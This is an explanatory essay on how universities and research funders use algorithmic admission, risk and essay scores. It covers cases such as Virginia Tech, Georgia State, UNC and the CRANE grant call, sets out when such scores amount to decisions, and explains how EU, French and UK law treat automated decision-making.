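# When Algorithms Move from Informing University Decisions to Making Them: Accountability, Oversight and Appeal

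## How universities score and rank students

Universities decide whom to admit, which courses to suggest to students and whom to call in for extra help. Many now give part of this work to software that turns a person's records into a number. An admission score is a number or rank that a model gives to an application or to part of it. A risk score is a model's estimate, based on past students' records, of how likely a student is to fail, leave or not graduate. Universities introduced both as decision support, meaning that a person is supposed to weigh the output before deciding. Some systems now determine which files a person opens, or act on a student without anyone reviewing the output first. This makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result and how a student could contest it. Much of that difficulty starts with how people build the scores.

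### Admissions, advising and retention

The volume of applications puts pressure on admissions. The Common Application, which lets students apply to many US colleges at once, handled 9.4 million first-year applications in the 2025–26 season, 5 percent more than the year before, according to a letter from the House Committee on Education and Workforce. *AI will now read your medical school application*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, gives an estimate of more than 6,000 hours of faculty time a year for manual screening at New York University's medical school.

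Some admissions software marks essays, and some extracts courses and grades from transcripts. Georgia Tech introduced a transcript tool for transfer students in autumn 2025 so that staff would no longer have to type each course into a database, as Gecker reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (2025). The work is mostly clerical, but a misread grade will affect anything later calculated from the transcript. Other software predicts the chance that the university will admit an applicant, or the separate chance that an admitted applicant will enrol. Arizona State University has built enrolment models with the vendor Othot since 2018, according to The Journal of College Admission (2026).

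Advising software recommends courses and majors. A course recommender typically compares a student's record with those of earlier students and lists courses that similar students took or did well in. A recommender for majors works in much the same way, often by estimating the grades the student would get in a programme's core courses. The student or adviser sees a ranked list and pays less attention to the options near the bottom.

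Retention systems identify students who may drop out. Only 61.1 percent of US students who enrolled in 2019 had completed within six years, according to *Unlocking Student Success* (2026), by House Committee on Education and Workforce Democrats. Universities usually use early alerts, which are notices that a student may need help. An alert can be triggered by a simple rule, such as two missed assignments, or by a risk score. Georgia State University runs a well-known early-alert programme. Related models predict unmet need instead of likely failure. Georgia Tech, for example, has worked on predicting which incoming students will qualify for financial aid, because some eligible students miss the deadlines every year.

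### From past records to a decile

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) describe in detail the five steps they took to build an admission score for a highly selective US university.

1. They gathered past records: applications from the 2019–20 and 2020–21 admissions cycles, with high school grades, class rank, courses, essays, activities, intended major, legacy status and demographic details. They had no recommendation letters, and they left out SAT and ACT scores to imitate test-optional admissions.
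2. They chose a target, which is the thing the model has to predict. Theirs was whether the university had admitted the applicant.
3. They trained a model on those records, using gradient-boosted decision trees. This method builds a long series of small yes-or-no trees and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left behind.
4. They ran the model on each new application and got a probability of admission.
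5. They converted the probabilities into deciles, ten bands from 1 to 10 with 10 the most favourable, and admissions officers saw only the band.

The most important choice is what the model predicts. This model estimates whom the admissions office would have accepted in earlier years, so a high score reflects the office's past habits, not how well the applicant would do at the university. Lee and colleagues defend this choice because later grades don't exist when an application arrives, and because the office has several aims besides academic performance when it puts together a class.

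The last step loses information because a band shows only an applicant's rank, which is easy to misread as likelihood of admission. The university admitted 5.44 percent of the applicants in the study, so even if all of those admitted had been in the top band, barely more than half of that band would have got in. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (2023) describes a related weakness in a similar set of ten pools. Predicted and actual admission rates matched reasonably well pool by pool, and the model identified most of the applicants whom the university would reject, but the predicted probabilities of admitted applicants were spread across the entire range. An applicant in pool 10 was therefore not necessarily stronger than one in pool 9.

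At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone, but officers could use the bands to decide which files to read earlier. Early alerts require a definite threshold because an adviser either phones a student or doesn't. The university chooses the threshold, and the system flags students who score at or above it.

### Ten students and a cut-off

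In this example, which uses invented names and numbers, a university scores ten first-year students on their risk of leaving before the second year, and an adviser plans to phone everyone who scores 0.50 or more. Model B is discussed later.

| Student | Model A | Model B | What the student does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.91 (flag) | 0.88 (flag) | leaves |
| Ben | 0.78 (flag) | 0.71 (flag) | leaves |
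| Cal | 0.66 (flag) | 0.41 | stays |
| Dee | 0.58 (flag) | 0.45 | leaves |
| Eli | 0.52 (flag) | 0.55 (flag) | stays |
| Fay | 0.44 | 0.61 (flag) | stays |
| Gus | 0.37 | 0.57 (flag) | leaves |
| Hugo | 0.25 | 0.30 | stays |
| Ivy | 0.14 | 0.11 | stays |
| Jon | 0.06 | 0.09 | stays |

Model A flags five students. Three of them, Ana, Ben and Dee, leave. The other two, Cal and Eli, stay, so their flags are false alarms. Gus leaves but was not flagged, so he is a missed case. The model is right about seven of the ten students.

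With the cut-off at 0.60, the system flags only Ana, Ben and Cal, which leaves one false alarm and two missed cases, Dee and Gus. At 0.35 it flags seven students and misses nobody, but Cal, Eli and Fay are false alarms. Accuracy is seven out of ten at all three settings, so the university can't use it to choose between them. Someone has to judge how bad an unnecessary phone call is compared with missing a student who leaves, though in practice the choice may depend on how many calls advisers have time to make. If flagged students lost a place on a course instead of getting a friendly call, the university would need to weigh these errors very differently.

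The table also holds only if nobody acts on the flags. If the adviser phones Cal and Cal stays, the records won't show whether the flag was a false alarm or the call worked.

With the cut-off back at 0.50, Model B also flags five students, raises two false alarms, misses one case and is right about seven out of ten. The two models are therefore equal on any summary of errors, but they disagree about Cal, Dee, Fay and Gus. Dee is going to leave, and whether Dee gets a call depends on which model the university happened to install. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions.

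*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) distinguishes multiplicity, which is whether a prediction could have come out otherwise under an equally valid model, from accuracy, which is whether the prediction is correct. However, the paper cites a result that the expected rate of disagreement between independently trained models is roughly their error rate, which suggests that multiplicity will be worst where predictions are least accurate.

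Lee and colleagues measured how much a change in training data can alter the rankings of real applicants. They trained two models in the same way on the same kinds of information, except that one learned from a single past admissions cycle and the other from two. Given a random admitted applicant and a random rejected one from the 2020–21 cycle, one model ranked the admitted applicant higher about 87 percent of the time and the other about 88 percent. But the models disagreed on the decile of 73.2 percent of 19,545 new applicants. Some of this disagreement results from the ten-band scale, since about a third of all applicants differed by a single band. But the paper's counts also imply that about one applicant in five differed by three bands or more. Disagreement was lowest at the two ends of the scale and highest in the middle, where admissions officers find the decision hardest.

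In other cases, equally good models may disagree much less. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined scores that predict reoffending and found that many equally good models can exist and still agree about most people, so the theoretical worst case overstates the problem. A university can find out how much its own models disagree only by training several and comparing their predictions for its own students.

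### Who does what

The provider is the body that builds or sells a system, and the deployer is the body that uses it on people. At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), the provider is Measurement Incorporated, a testing company in nearby Durham, and the deployer is the admissions office. According to *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025), a report in UNC's student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, the company's Project Essay Grade engine matches characteristics of an essay's text with the scores that human graders gave to earlier essays and predicts a score from the comparison, rather than reading the essay as a human grader would. This is the method described above, with a grader's score as the target.

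*Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (The Daily Tar Heel, 2025) reports that UNC supplied scores from its strongest evaluators to train an essay-scoring engine. After pilots in 2018 and 2019, the university approved a model that marks essays from one to four. The admissions office sends essays to a company without identifying information and gets scores back. The contract's maximum total budget had grown to almost $200,000, while applications rose 57 percent over five cycles. Readers can override a score, and Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, said she didn't think a decision would ever rest "on that score alone".

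Even if an automatic essay score means little for a clear case, it can matter more for a borderline one. *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (The Daily Tar Heel, 2025) describes internal presentations from January 2023 that set out changes to meet enrolment targets, including moving 700 North Carolina residents out of the admit pool. The presentations included instructions for application readers to pay attention to the automatic essay scores, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when reversing decisions.

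The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) gives faculty a larger role. Applicants who submit a research project upload it to an AI chatbot, which interviews them about it on video, and faculty review the recording to judge whether the work is the applicant's own. The tool, VIVA, is made by InitialView and helped screen roughly 10 percent of recent early applicants, the Los Angeles Times reported. By August 2026, the interview was required for applicants submitting research papers, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Uncover All AI-Generated Fabrications*.

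Advising and retention usually involve no committee. A vendor or the university's own data office builds the model, an adviser gets a list of students, and those students get an email or a call, often without knowing that a score prompted it.

### How far the practice has spread

The most careful count comes from the College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of the 2024–25 admissions cycle.

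| Use of AI in admissions | Using it | Considering it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 33% | – |
| Statistical enrolment analytics | 13% | 50% |
| Sorting and processing applications | 5% | – |
| Qualitative analysis of written materials | 3% | 19% |
| Automated scoring of written materials | 1% | 16% |

These numbers are small and come from a small sample. The College Board approached about 2,800 institutions, of which 345 responded and between 262 and 277 answered the questions on AI, so one percent is about three colleges. The survey also predates Virginia Tech's AI essay reader, introduced in autumn 2025. Questions about AI also miss older methods, which can rank applicants without machine learning. Thirty-eight percent of colleges put at least some applicants through an institutional formula, and 35 percent offer at least some applicants automatic admission for meeting state or system criteria.

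Much higher figures circulate, but most measure something else, and none of the surveys described here shows how many students get a score. Lee and colleagues repeat an industry estimate that roughly half of admissions offices used AI tools by 2023. A 50 percent figure for that year comes from a survey by a company called Intelligent, according to The Mix's *AI and education* (2025), and it covers AI use of any kind. *Less Than 10% of Higher Education Has No Intention of Adopting AI* (Sutherland, 2026) reports a 2026 survey by Ellucian, which sells software to universities. In that survey, 66 percent of respondents said their institution was using AI, up from 49 percent a year earlier, but this could include uses such as a library chatbot. Acuity Insights, an admissions assessment company, surveyed 160 admissions leaders in four countries, and just over half said they believed AI would transform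 how universities evaluate applicants, according to EdScoop. That result measures expectations rather than current use, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

Colleges also have reasons to keep quiet, so self-reported figures may be too low for the uses that matter most to applicants. Emily Pacheco, who co-leads an AI group at the National Association for College Admission Counseling, told The Journal of College Admission that "universities are scared" and think silence is safer. UNC had been scoring essays for about five years before its student newspaper found out, and Measurement Incorporated's public client list included no universities.

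Congress has now asked for better data. On September 7, 2026 Tim Walberg, the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, with three questions:

- How do colleges use AI in admissions and in selecting students for their own scholarships, and how widespread is this?
- How do they monitor that use to make sure that outputs are accurate and treat applicants impartially?
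- How do selected colleges identify and address applicants' own use of AI, and how effective have they found these efforts?

Walberg's letter notes that some colleges publicly insist that AI only supplements human review, but that other reports suggest some colleges "use, or are considering using, AI tools to make final admissions decisions". The letter names no college and cites no source for this, so the claim is a reason to investigate but not yet evidence that the practice exists. The letter's questions to the GAO don't cover advising or retention, so even a full answer would leave out risk scores and early alerts.

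## Informing, steering and making a decision

A college that says its software only supplements human review and a critic who says the software makes decisions may be describing the same system. Neither description covers what a staff member would have to do for a particular student to get a different result, which is the most important detail. The staff member may only need to disagree with a score, or may have to open a file that nobody has any reason to open.

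### Six roles for a system

Six roles cover most of what universities do with scores. The table applies each to an invented case in which a student asks for a hardship grant.

| Role | What it means | The hardship grant | For a different outcome, a person must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | The output describes the case and points to no outcome | The system adds up the student's income and rent | Judge the case differently |
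| Recommends | The output points to an outcome, but nothing happens until a person acts | The system suggests a refusal | Disagree with the output |
| Sets the default | An outcome takes effect unless a person intervenes | A refusal goes out on Friday unless an officer cancels it | Notice the case and override it in time |
| Sorts cases | The output settles which cases a person sees, in what order, or at all | The application goes to the bottom of the queue | Open a file that the system has put out of reach |
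| Fixes the outcome under a rule | An existing rule turns the output into an outcome, and nobody judges the case | The office refuses everyone who scores under 40 | Change the rule or make an exception |
| Acts by itself | The system carries out a step that no person starts or approves | The system scores the application and emails the refusal | Switch the system off beforehand or undo the step afterwards |

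A quick way to classify a system is to ask what would happen if staff did their usual work but nobody considered a particular student's case. If the system supplies information or recommends, the student would get no answer, because a person has to give one. In the other four roles, the student would still get an answer, although if the system sorts files, this depends on what the office does with unread ones.

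Strictly speaking, decision support covers only supplying information and making recommendations. A decision is automated when a system determines an outcome for a person without a human judgement that could change it. This happens when a system determines outcomes under a rule, or acts by itself on something that matters to the student. Defaults and sorting can be either decision support or automated decisions, depending on whether there is meaningful human review, meaning review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome.

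The scale doesn't measure harm. A system that emails every student about a library deadline acts by itself, but few people would mind. A recommendation to expel someone is far more serious, even if a careful committee reviews it.

The lower roles can also be hard to tell apart. Gecker reported that Stony Brook University in New York has tested AI that summarizes essays and recommendation letters and picks out things such as an illness or a parent's death. The summary supplies information, but an officer who reads nothing else can't take into account a death that it leaves out. UNC's admissions website describes its AI programs as providing "data points" about essays and transcripts. But a mark from one to four is closer to a recommendation, since a one already counts against the applicant.

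### Virginia Tech's essay reader

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Until 2025, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third person read it if their scores differed by more than four points. For the 2025–26 admissions cycle, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two readers with an AI model. A second person now reads the essay only if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points.

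Suppose the human reader gives an essay an 8. Any AI score from 6 to 10 counts as agreement, and nobody else reads the essay. If the AI gives it an 11, the gap is three points and a second person reads it.

The university describes the AI as confirming the human score. It doesn't explain how the two scores combine, so the AI's 9 may not change the essay's score at all. But because the AI gave a 9, no second person will read the essay and challenge the first reader's 8. If a second person would have given it a 5, the applicant would have had an 8 and a 5 under the old system, but now the 5 is never given.

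The AI therefore has different roles in two decisions. In the admission decision, it contributes to one essay score in a large file, which puts it low on the scale. In the smaller decision about whether a second person reads the essay, it determines the outcome under a rule. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* state that admissions professionals make all final admission decisions and that the AI "does not make decisions". The first claim can be true, but the second is too broad because it also covers the decision about a second reader.

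The new rule does have advantages. Human scores of 8 and 11 would not have led to a third reading under the old threshold, but a human 8 and an AI 11 now send the essay to another reader, so the AI score can help catch a careless reading that the old system would have missed. A very low AI score also triggers a human reading, so it can't fail an essay by itself.

The AI's agreement with a human reader may not be very reassuring. The university trained the model on past essays and the scoring rubric, so it may reproduce past readers' habits and agree with a human reader where both are wrong. People and software can also agree on a result for different reasons. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, compared its AI screening tool with human reviewers. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that when both had failed an entry, the reviewers thought at least one of the AI's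 selected reasons was wrong 53 percent of the time. But they judged 63 percent of its written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

Juan Espinoza, Virginia Tech's vice provost for enrolment management, estimated the time saved at 8,000 hours or more, Gecker reported. Reading four essays from each of 57,622 applicants, at two minutes an essay, would take about 7,700 hours. The estimate is therefore roughly the time needed for one complete human reading of every essay, so Virginia Tech either expects second human readings to be rare or left them out of the estimate.

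### When reading time runs out

At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, officers could use admission scores to choose which files to read earlier. This is triage, which means using a score to decide which cases a person examines or in what order.

If officers read every application with equal care, the order they read them in hardly matters. But suppose an office has 1,000 applications ranked by score, has time to read only 700 before decisions are due, and rejects the rest. The applicant in place 701 is rejected without anyone considering the application. This cut-off depends on the number of readers, not on the admissions policy, and it might move to place 600 if two readers fall ill. If the office published a threshold instead, it would at least have chosen the cut-off and could defend it.

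The effect can be milder and harder to notice. If an office makes offers as it reads, later files compete for fewer places, and the readers may be tired by then.

Whether a model informs a decision or makes it depends largely on what happens to the applications it scores badly. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, which funds biomedical research, trained a model on successful applications from earlier years and uses it to find weak proposals. In one round, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the model marked 122 of 714 applications as having a low chance of success. Two human reviewers checked them and kept 46 under consideration, and the foundation rejected the other 76. The model therefore only recommended rejection. Without the human check, the same scores would have determined the outcome for all 122.

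Few of the 46 rescued proposals probably won money, since the foundation funded only 34 of the 638 that went on to specialist review. So the check may have changed few final results, but it meant that a person looked at every application before the foundation rejected it.

### Alerts to advisers and messages to students

Georgia State University's early-alert system triggers more than 100,000 alerts a year. Each one goes to the adviser assigned to the student, who chooses between a phone call, a meeting, a text and a routine email. Timothy Renick, who runs the university's National Institute for Student Success, said in The EDU Ledger's *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble, Who Is Responsible* that "AI never responds to alerts." He also said Georgia State never uses the scores to keep students out of competitive majors such as nursing.

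An alert is a recommendation that someone look at a student's case. The system sorts the remaining students. In quieter parts of the term, Georgia State's advisers run what Renick calls "campaigns", in which they work through the students most likely to run out of financial aid before they finish a degree. An adviser at a large public university may have 400 or more students, and spending half an hour on each would take at least 200 hours. A student whom the model wrongly ranks as safe may wait a long time for a call unless an adviser gets in touch without a prompt.

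EAB, which helped Georgia State build its original system, now sells a more ambitious student-management platform called *Navigate360*. According to its product page, the software detects problems early and "launches the right next step autonomously". It can message students who miss a step or stop responding, send a referral to the financial aid office when it finds a gap in a student's aid, and use grades and activity on course websites to prompt alerts and campaigns. Other companies sell similar tools. The EDU Ledger names ibl.ai's MentorAI and SEAtS ONE, whose agents contact students without waiting for staff to log in.

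A student might stop logging in because of a hospital stay. At Georgia State, the alert goes to an adviser, who may already know about the stay and can leave the student alone. An autonomous system sends the student a message unless someone has already switched off the automation or excluded the student.

EAB's *Navigate360 FAQ* (2025) says the platform's AI isn't automated decision-making under current privacy laws. This could be legally correct even if the software acts by itself, since a reminder may be too minor to count as a legal decision. It's unclear how many universities use the autonomous functions. EAB says more than 500 institutions use its AI tools, but the customers it quotes mostly praise help with drafting emails, which staff can edit before sending.

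If a student mentions mental health to Georgia State's chatbot, the software doesn't reply but automatically forwards the message to a person in the Dean of Students Office. A university that wants more human judgement therefore doesn't have to avoid automation everywhere, because an automated system can also bring a person in.

### A grant call that rejected half the proposals unread

The clearest recent example of software replacing a human reader involved academics rather than students. In June 2026, CRANE, a UK network of cybersecurity researchers, invited proposals for pilot projects worth up to £50,000 each, from a total of about £580,000. A research council within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, pays for the network. CRANE's suggested topics included how to keep meaningful human control and avoid automation bias, the habit of trusting automated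 output too readily.

In its call document, CRANE (2026) warned applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment". It promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. AI then rejected half of the proposals before any human had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Within ten days of that report, after a backlash from academics, CRANE committed to reassessing every application (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

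The promise about the panel was compatible with what happened, because a panel can make every final ranking decision about the proposals that reach it. The promise about reviewers meant nothing for the rejected half, since there were no human reviews for anyone to be accountable for. For those applicants, the tool described in the press as "triage" determined the outcome under a rule. Even if a member of staff set the cut-off and sent out the rejections, nobody had judged the individual proposals. CRANE had to reopen the process for any of them to get a different result.

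UKRI's plans were more cautious. The changes it announced for October 2026 onwards included a test of initial triage by staff. Its work on AI-assisted assessment was to begin with a retrospective trial, comparing an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. Such a trial can show how many good proposals a tool would reject, without any applicant losing out.

Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, compared language models' scores with reviewers' scores for 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best of six open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, rejecting the half that the model scored lowest would discard about 41 percent of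 the proposals that reviewers would have placed in the top half, compared with 50 percent if the rejections were drawn by lot.

But human reviewers don't agree much either. The correlation between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.24, against 0.19 between the model and individual reviewers, so a single human reader rejecting half the field wouldn't do much better. The gap was wider at the panel stage, where panellists' correlation with each other averaged 0.38 and the model's correlation with them averaged 0.14. Yusuf concludes that such scores are too weak to replace experts on the final panel but might help identify the weakest proposals for fast rejection, which would normally mean cutting far fewer than half. The models in the study were small, and CRANE's tool may have been better. A more accurate tool would have rejected fewer good proposals, but still no person would have read the ones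 it rejected.

### Can a system decide without formal authority?

The argument that an algorithmic system can make a decision starts from the idea that deciding a case means settling which of several outcomes will happen. Suppose that a different score would have led to a different outcome, and that nobody with the power to intervene looked at the case or had a realistic chance to. The score, rather than any signature added afterwards, then settled the outcome. This holds even if the university's rules give the system no powers. A secretary who chooses which letters reach a minister can likewise settle some matters without signing anything.

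A milder version of this worry has existed in advising for years. According to The EDU Ledger, Manuela Ekowo and Iris Palmer of the think tank New America warned that predictive analytics could entrench inequities if institutions treated a risk score as a verdict rather than the start of a conversation with the student.

The reply is that whoever gives final sign-off makes the decision. Only an officer or a panel can admit or reject an applicant, and a score has no effect until one of them adopts it. School grades and teachers' references also tip borderline cases, but nobody concludes that the teacher made the decision. A threshold is a human choice too, which the office makes once for all applicants instead of case by case. Letting staff claim that the system decided would also give them an excuse for results they should answer for.

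The practical concern holds whatever one thinks of the rest, because CRANE had to answer for its rejections however it produced them. But an organisation can be answerable for an outcome that none of its people judged. Somebody at CRANE presumably chose to use AI to narrow the field, but nobody read a given proposal and chose to reject it. The comparison with school grades fails for a similar reason. An officer sees a grade alongside the rest of the file and can give it less weight than usual, whereas nobody sees file 701. A signature therefore matters only to the extent that the signer can refuse, which requires knowing enough about the case to have a reason to.

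The argument against sign-off can also go too far. If everything that influences an outcome counts as deciding it, then every transcript does, and the word "deciding" is no longer useful. The claim can be limited by asking what a person would have had to do to change the outcome, since discounting a grade takes a moment's thought, while rescuing an unread file takes effort that nobody has a reason to make.

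How often reviewers overturn a model's output helps show whether their approval is a formality. The reviewers at "la Caixa" overturned 38 percent of the model's flags, so theirs clearly was not. A reviewer who never overturns anything may be approving scores without looking, or may have checked carefully and found nothing wrong.

### How systems drift

A system's role can grow without anyone deciding that it should. The most common cause is probably a rise in the number of cases to decide. Virginia Tech's first-year applications rose by 10.2 percent in one year, to a fifth consecutive record. Applications to 12 research funders around the world rose by 57 percent between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*. The institute also describes AI agents that can write and submit proposals by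 themselves, so one more application takes almost no effort.

Suppose a team has 3,000 hours to read 9,000 files, or 20 minutes for each. If applications rise by 57 percent, it has less than 13 minutes for each. Officers who used to check the system's recommendation against the file may start to accept it unless something looks odd, which makes the recommendation a default. If applications keep rising, officers may stop opening the low-scoring files, and the system is then sorting cases. All this can happen without any change to the software, and the university probably still describes it as decision support.

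Staffing has a similar effect and is harder to reverse, because an office that has reassigned its readers or let them go can't easily return to the old process. To restore a second human reading of every essay, Virginia Tech would need about 38 more hours a year from each of its 200 readers. Admissions offices are turning to AI to streamline staff work as funding pressures grow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026). Targets for speed add to the pressure. UKRI aims to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031, partly through automation, while promising to keep human judgement central.

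Software updates can move a system several places along the scale at once. EAB's Navigate360 has used machine learning to score students' need for support since 2015. By August 2025, EAB had added AI agents, which it defined as systems that can act "without constant human input", to draft messages and course plans. It planned three more, including one to prompt actions such as alerts and another to launch advising campaigns. By the summer of 2026, it was advertising autonomous next steps. A university that bought a risk score for its advisers could therefore end up with a system that writes to students by itself, under the same product name. According to EAB's FAQ, each university can turn any agent on or off, so the university keeps control, but an administrator may make the choice just by changing a setting.

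## Where the law draws the line

Several laws protect people when a machine makes a decision about them, and some also apply when a machine only influences the decision. The thresholds differ, so using the same software can count as automated decision-making in one country but not in another.

- An essay scorer works beside a human reader, as at Virginia Tech, and its score settles whether a second person reads the essay.
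- An admission score sorts 1,000 applications, and the office rejects the lowest 300 unread.
- A risk score triggers an early alert, which goes to an adviser, as at Georgia State, or straight to the student as an automatic message.

Virginia Tech and Georgia State mostly fall outside the European laws, so those tests matter mainly for European universities that adopt similar systems.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

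Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention. University admission isn't among them, but losing a university place is surely at least as serious as losing a loan. A reminder to log in to a course website has too minor an effect to fall under the rule.

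If "solely" were read literally, a university could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" on every score. EU data protection authorities ruled this out in 2017 with guidelines that require human involvement to be more than "a token review", according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million over a system that automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and could permanently deactivate those whose ratings stayed low. The authority found no adequate human review, according to *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026). Uber said it would appeal. A minimum driver rating works much like a cut-off score for admission.

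In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so a university can break it even if no student objects. The article allows exceptions if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Universities would have trouble relying on contract or consent. Automation is hardly necessary for a contract if staff read every application the year before, and consent means little if applicants who refuse lose the chance of a place. The remaining exception requires a specific law, which a university can't pass itself. The GDPR's preamble also says such decisions should not concern a child, which is relevant to the many applicants who are 17, although the preamble only guides interpretation and isn't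 binding.

The 300 unread applications meet all three conditions. The essay scorer probably doesn't, because a person reads every essay and other people decide on admission. An early alert falls outside Article 22 when an adviser uses their own judgement in the case. An automatic message involves no such judgement, but its effect is usually too small to count. If the same alert stopped a student's bursary or blocked enrolment for the next term, the effect would be serious enough to count.

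### When a score is itself the decision

The judgment is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what data the agency held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

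The court rejected that argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score played a determining role.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not owe the woman an explanation of the score. The lender might owe her one, but it generally wouldn't have the information. If the score itself counts as a decision, the agency has to explain it.

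The ruling did not specify how often decisions must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behaved. A university would need similar evidence about its own staff. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, a flag from the model led to early rejection 62 percent of the time, which is well short of "almost all".

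The lenders' test doesn't work as well for selective universities. A university that admits 5 percent of its applicants will reject almost everyone with a low score, but also almost everyone with a middling one. Officers who never looked at the scores could produce the same pattern. Better evidence would be the algorithmic sensitivity of the decisions, which is how much they change when officers see a more favourable score for the same person.

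The ruling means that Article 22 can apply to a company that sells scores, not just to its customer. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains this for credit agencies. Whether it applies to other companies depends on how they work with their customers. SCHUFA collects its own data and supplies many lenders. A company that interviews or tests an applicant once and sends the score to several universities would be in a similar position. Measurement Incorporated, by contrast, scores essays that UNC sends it. In Europe, a company like that would probably count as a processor, which handles data on a client's instructions, and the university would be responsible for both the score and the decision.

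Whether a score legally counts as a decision depends on how the university uses it, even if the vendor describes its product as decision support. One university might treat a risk score as a reason to phone a student, while another might use the same software to refuse a scholarship to everyone above 0.50. Only the second use would be likely to make the score a decision.

### How France allocated university places

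The clearest ruling on automated university admission came from France, before the GDPR applied. From 2011, the national platform Admission Post-Bac (APB) handled applications for the first year of higher education and let candidates list up to 24 choices. Selective courses ranked their own applicants and could use a module on the platform to weigh grades, CVs or interview results.

Non-selective courses, which include most ordinary university degrees, were in principle open to anyone who had passed the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam. But some had more applicants than places. The CNIL's *Décision n°2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017), a formal notice from France's data protection authority, describes how the platform chose between applicants.

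1. An algorithm ranked the candidates for each course by their school district, then by how high they had placed the course on their list, and then by family situation. The criteria came from the education code.
2. Candidates who were still level got a random number, which settled their order.
3. A second algorithm sent out offers over three rounds, with one offer per candidate in each round. Candidates could accept, refuse, or hold the offer while hoping for a course higher on their list.

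If two unmarried 18-year-olds from the same district both put psychology first and one place was left, a random number decided who got it. Their grades played no part, and the university had no control over the ranking.

The CNIL received a complaint in November 2016 and inspected the system in Toulouse the following March. It found that the platform was making decisions with legal effects, because a candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low for a non-selective course had no other way to get in. No person intervened in these decisions. When candidates objected, the ministry told them the course was full and cited the criteria in the code, but did not re-examine their cases.

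This broke a provision of France's 1978 data protection law that barred basing decisions with legal effects solely on automated profiling. The CNIL gave the ministry three months to stop making such decisions and, in particular, to ensure that a person could consider candidates' observations. It also found that the ministry had told candidates too little about the algorithm. The notice carried no fine, and the CNIL would close the matter if the ministry complied.

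APB used a few facts and a lottery rather than predictions, and Parliament had approved the criteria. The CNIL found that nobody had considered the individual candidate's case, although one could argue that people had already made the decision by passing a law and that the computer only carried it out.

But adding a reviewer to APB would have achieved little. When two candidates had the same district, preferences and family situation, the code provided no basis for choosing between them, so a reviewer would have had nothing in their applications to weigh.

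The law of March 8, 2018 on student guidance and success supplied those grounds. It replaced APB with a new platform, Parcoursup. If a non-selective course has too many applicants, the university now compares each candidate's plans, previous learning and skills with what the course requires. A committee examines the applications. France thus replaced the lottery with human judgement, but this made oversubscribed courses selective in practice, which many student groups opposed.

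Committees may still use software to calculate a first ranking. How much of these local formulas candidates may see became a separate dispute. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, ruled that a decision on an application can't rest solely on an algorithm. The committee, and then the head of the institution, must assess the application's merits. Under that reading, a French university could use a score to rank applications but could not reject the bottom 300 without reading them.

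### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The EU prohibits such decisions, with exceptions. The UK mostly allows them, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, contest the result and get a person to intervene. The main restriction applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. These require explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. An admissions model trained on ethnicity, or a risk score that uses disability records, would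 face this stricter rule.

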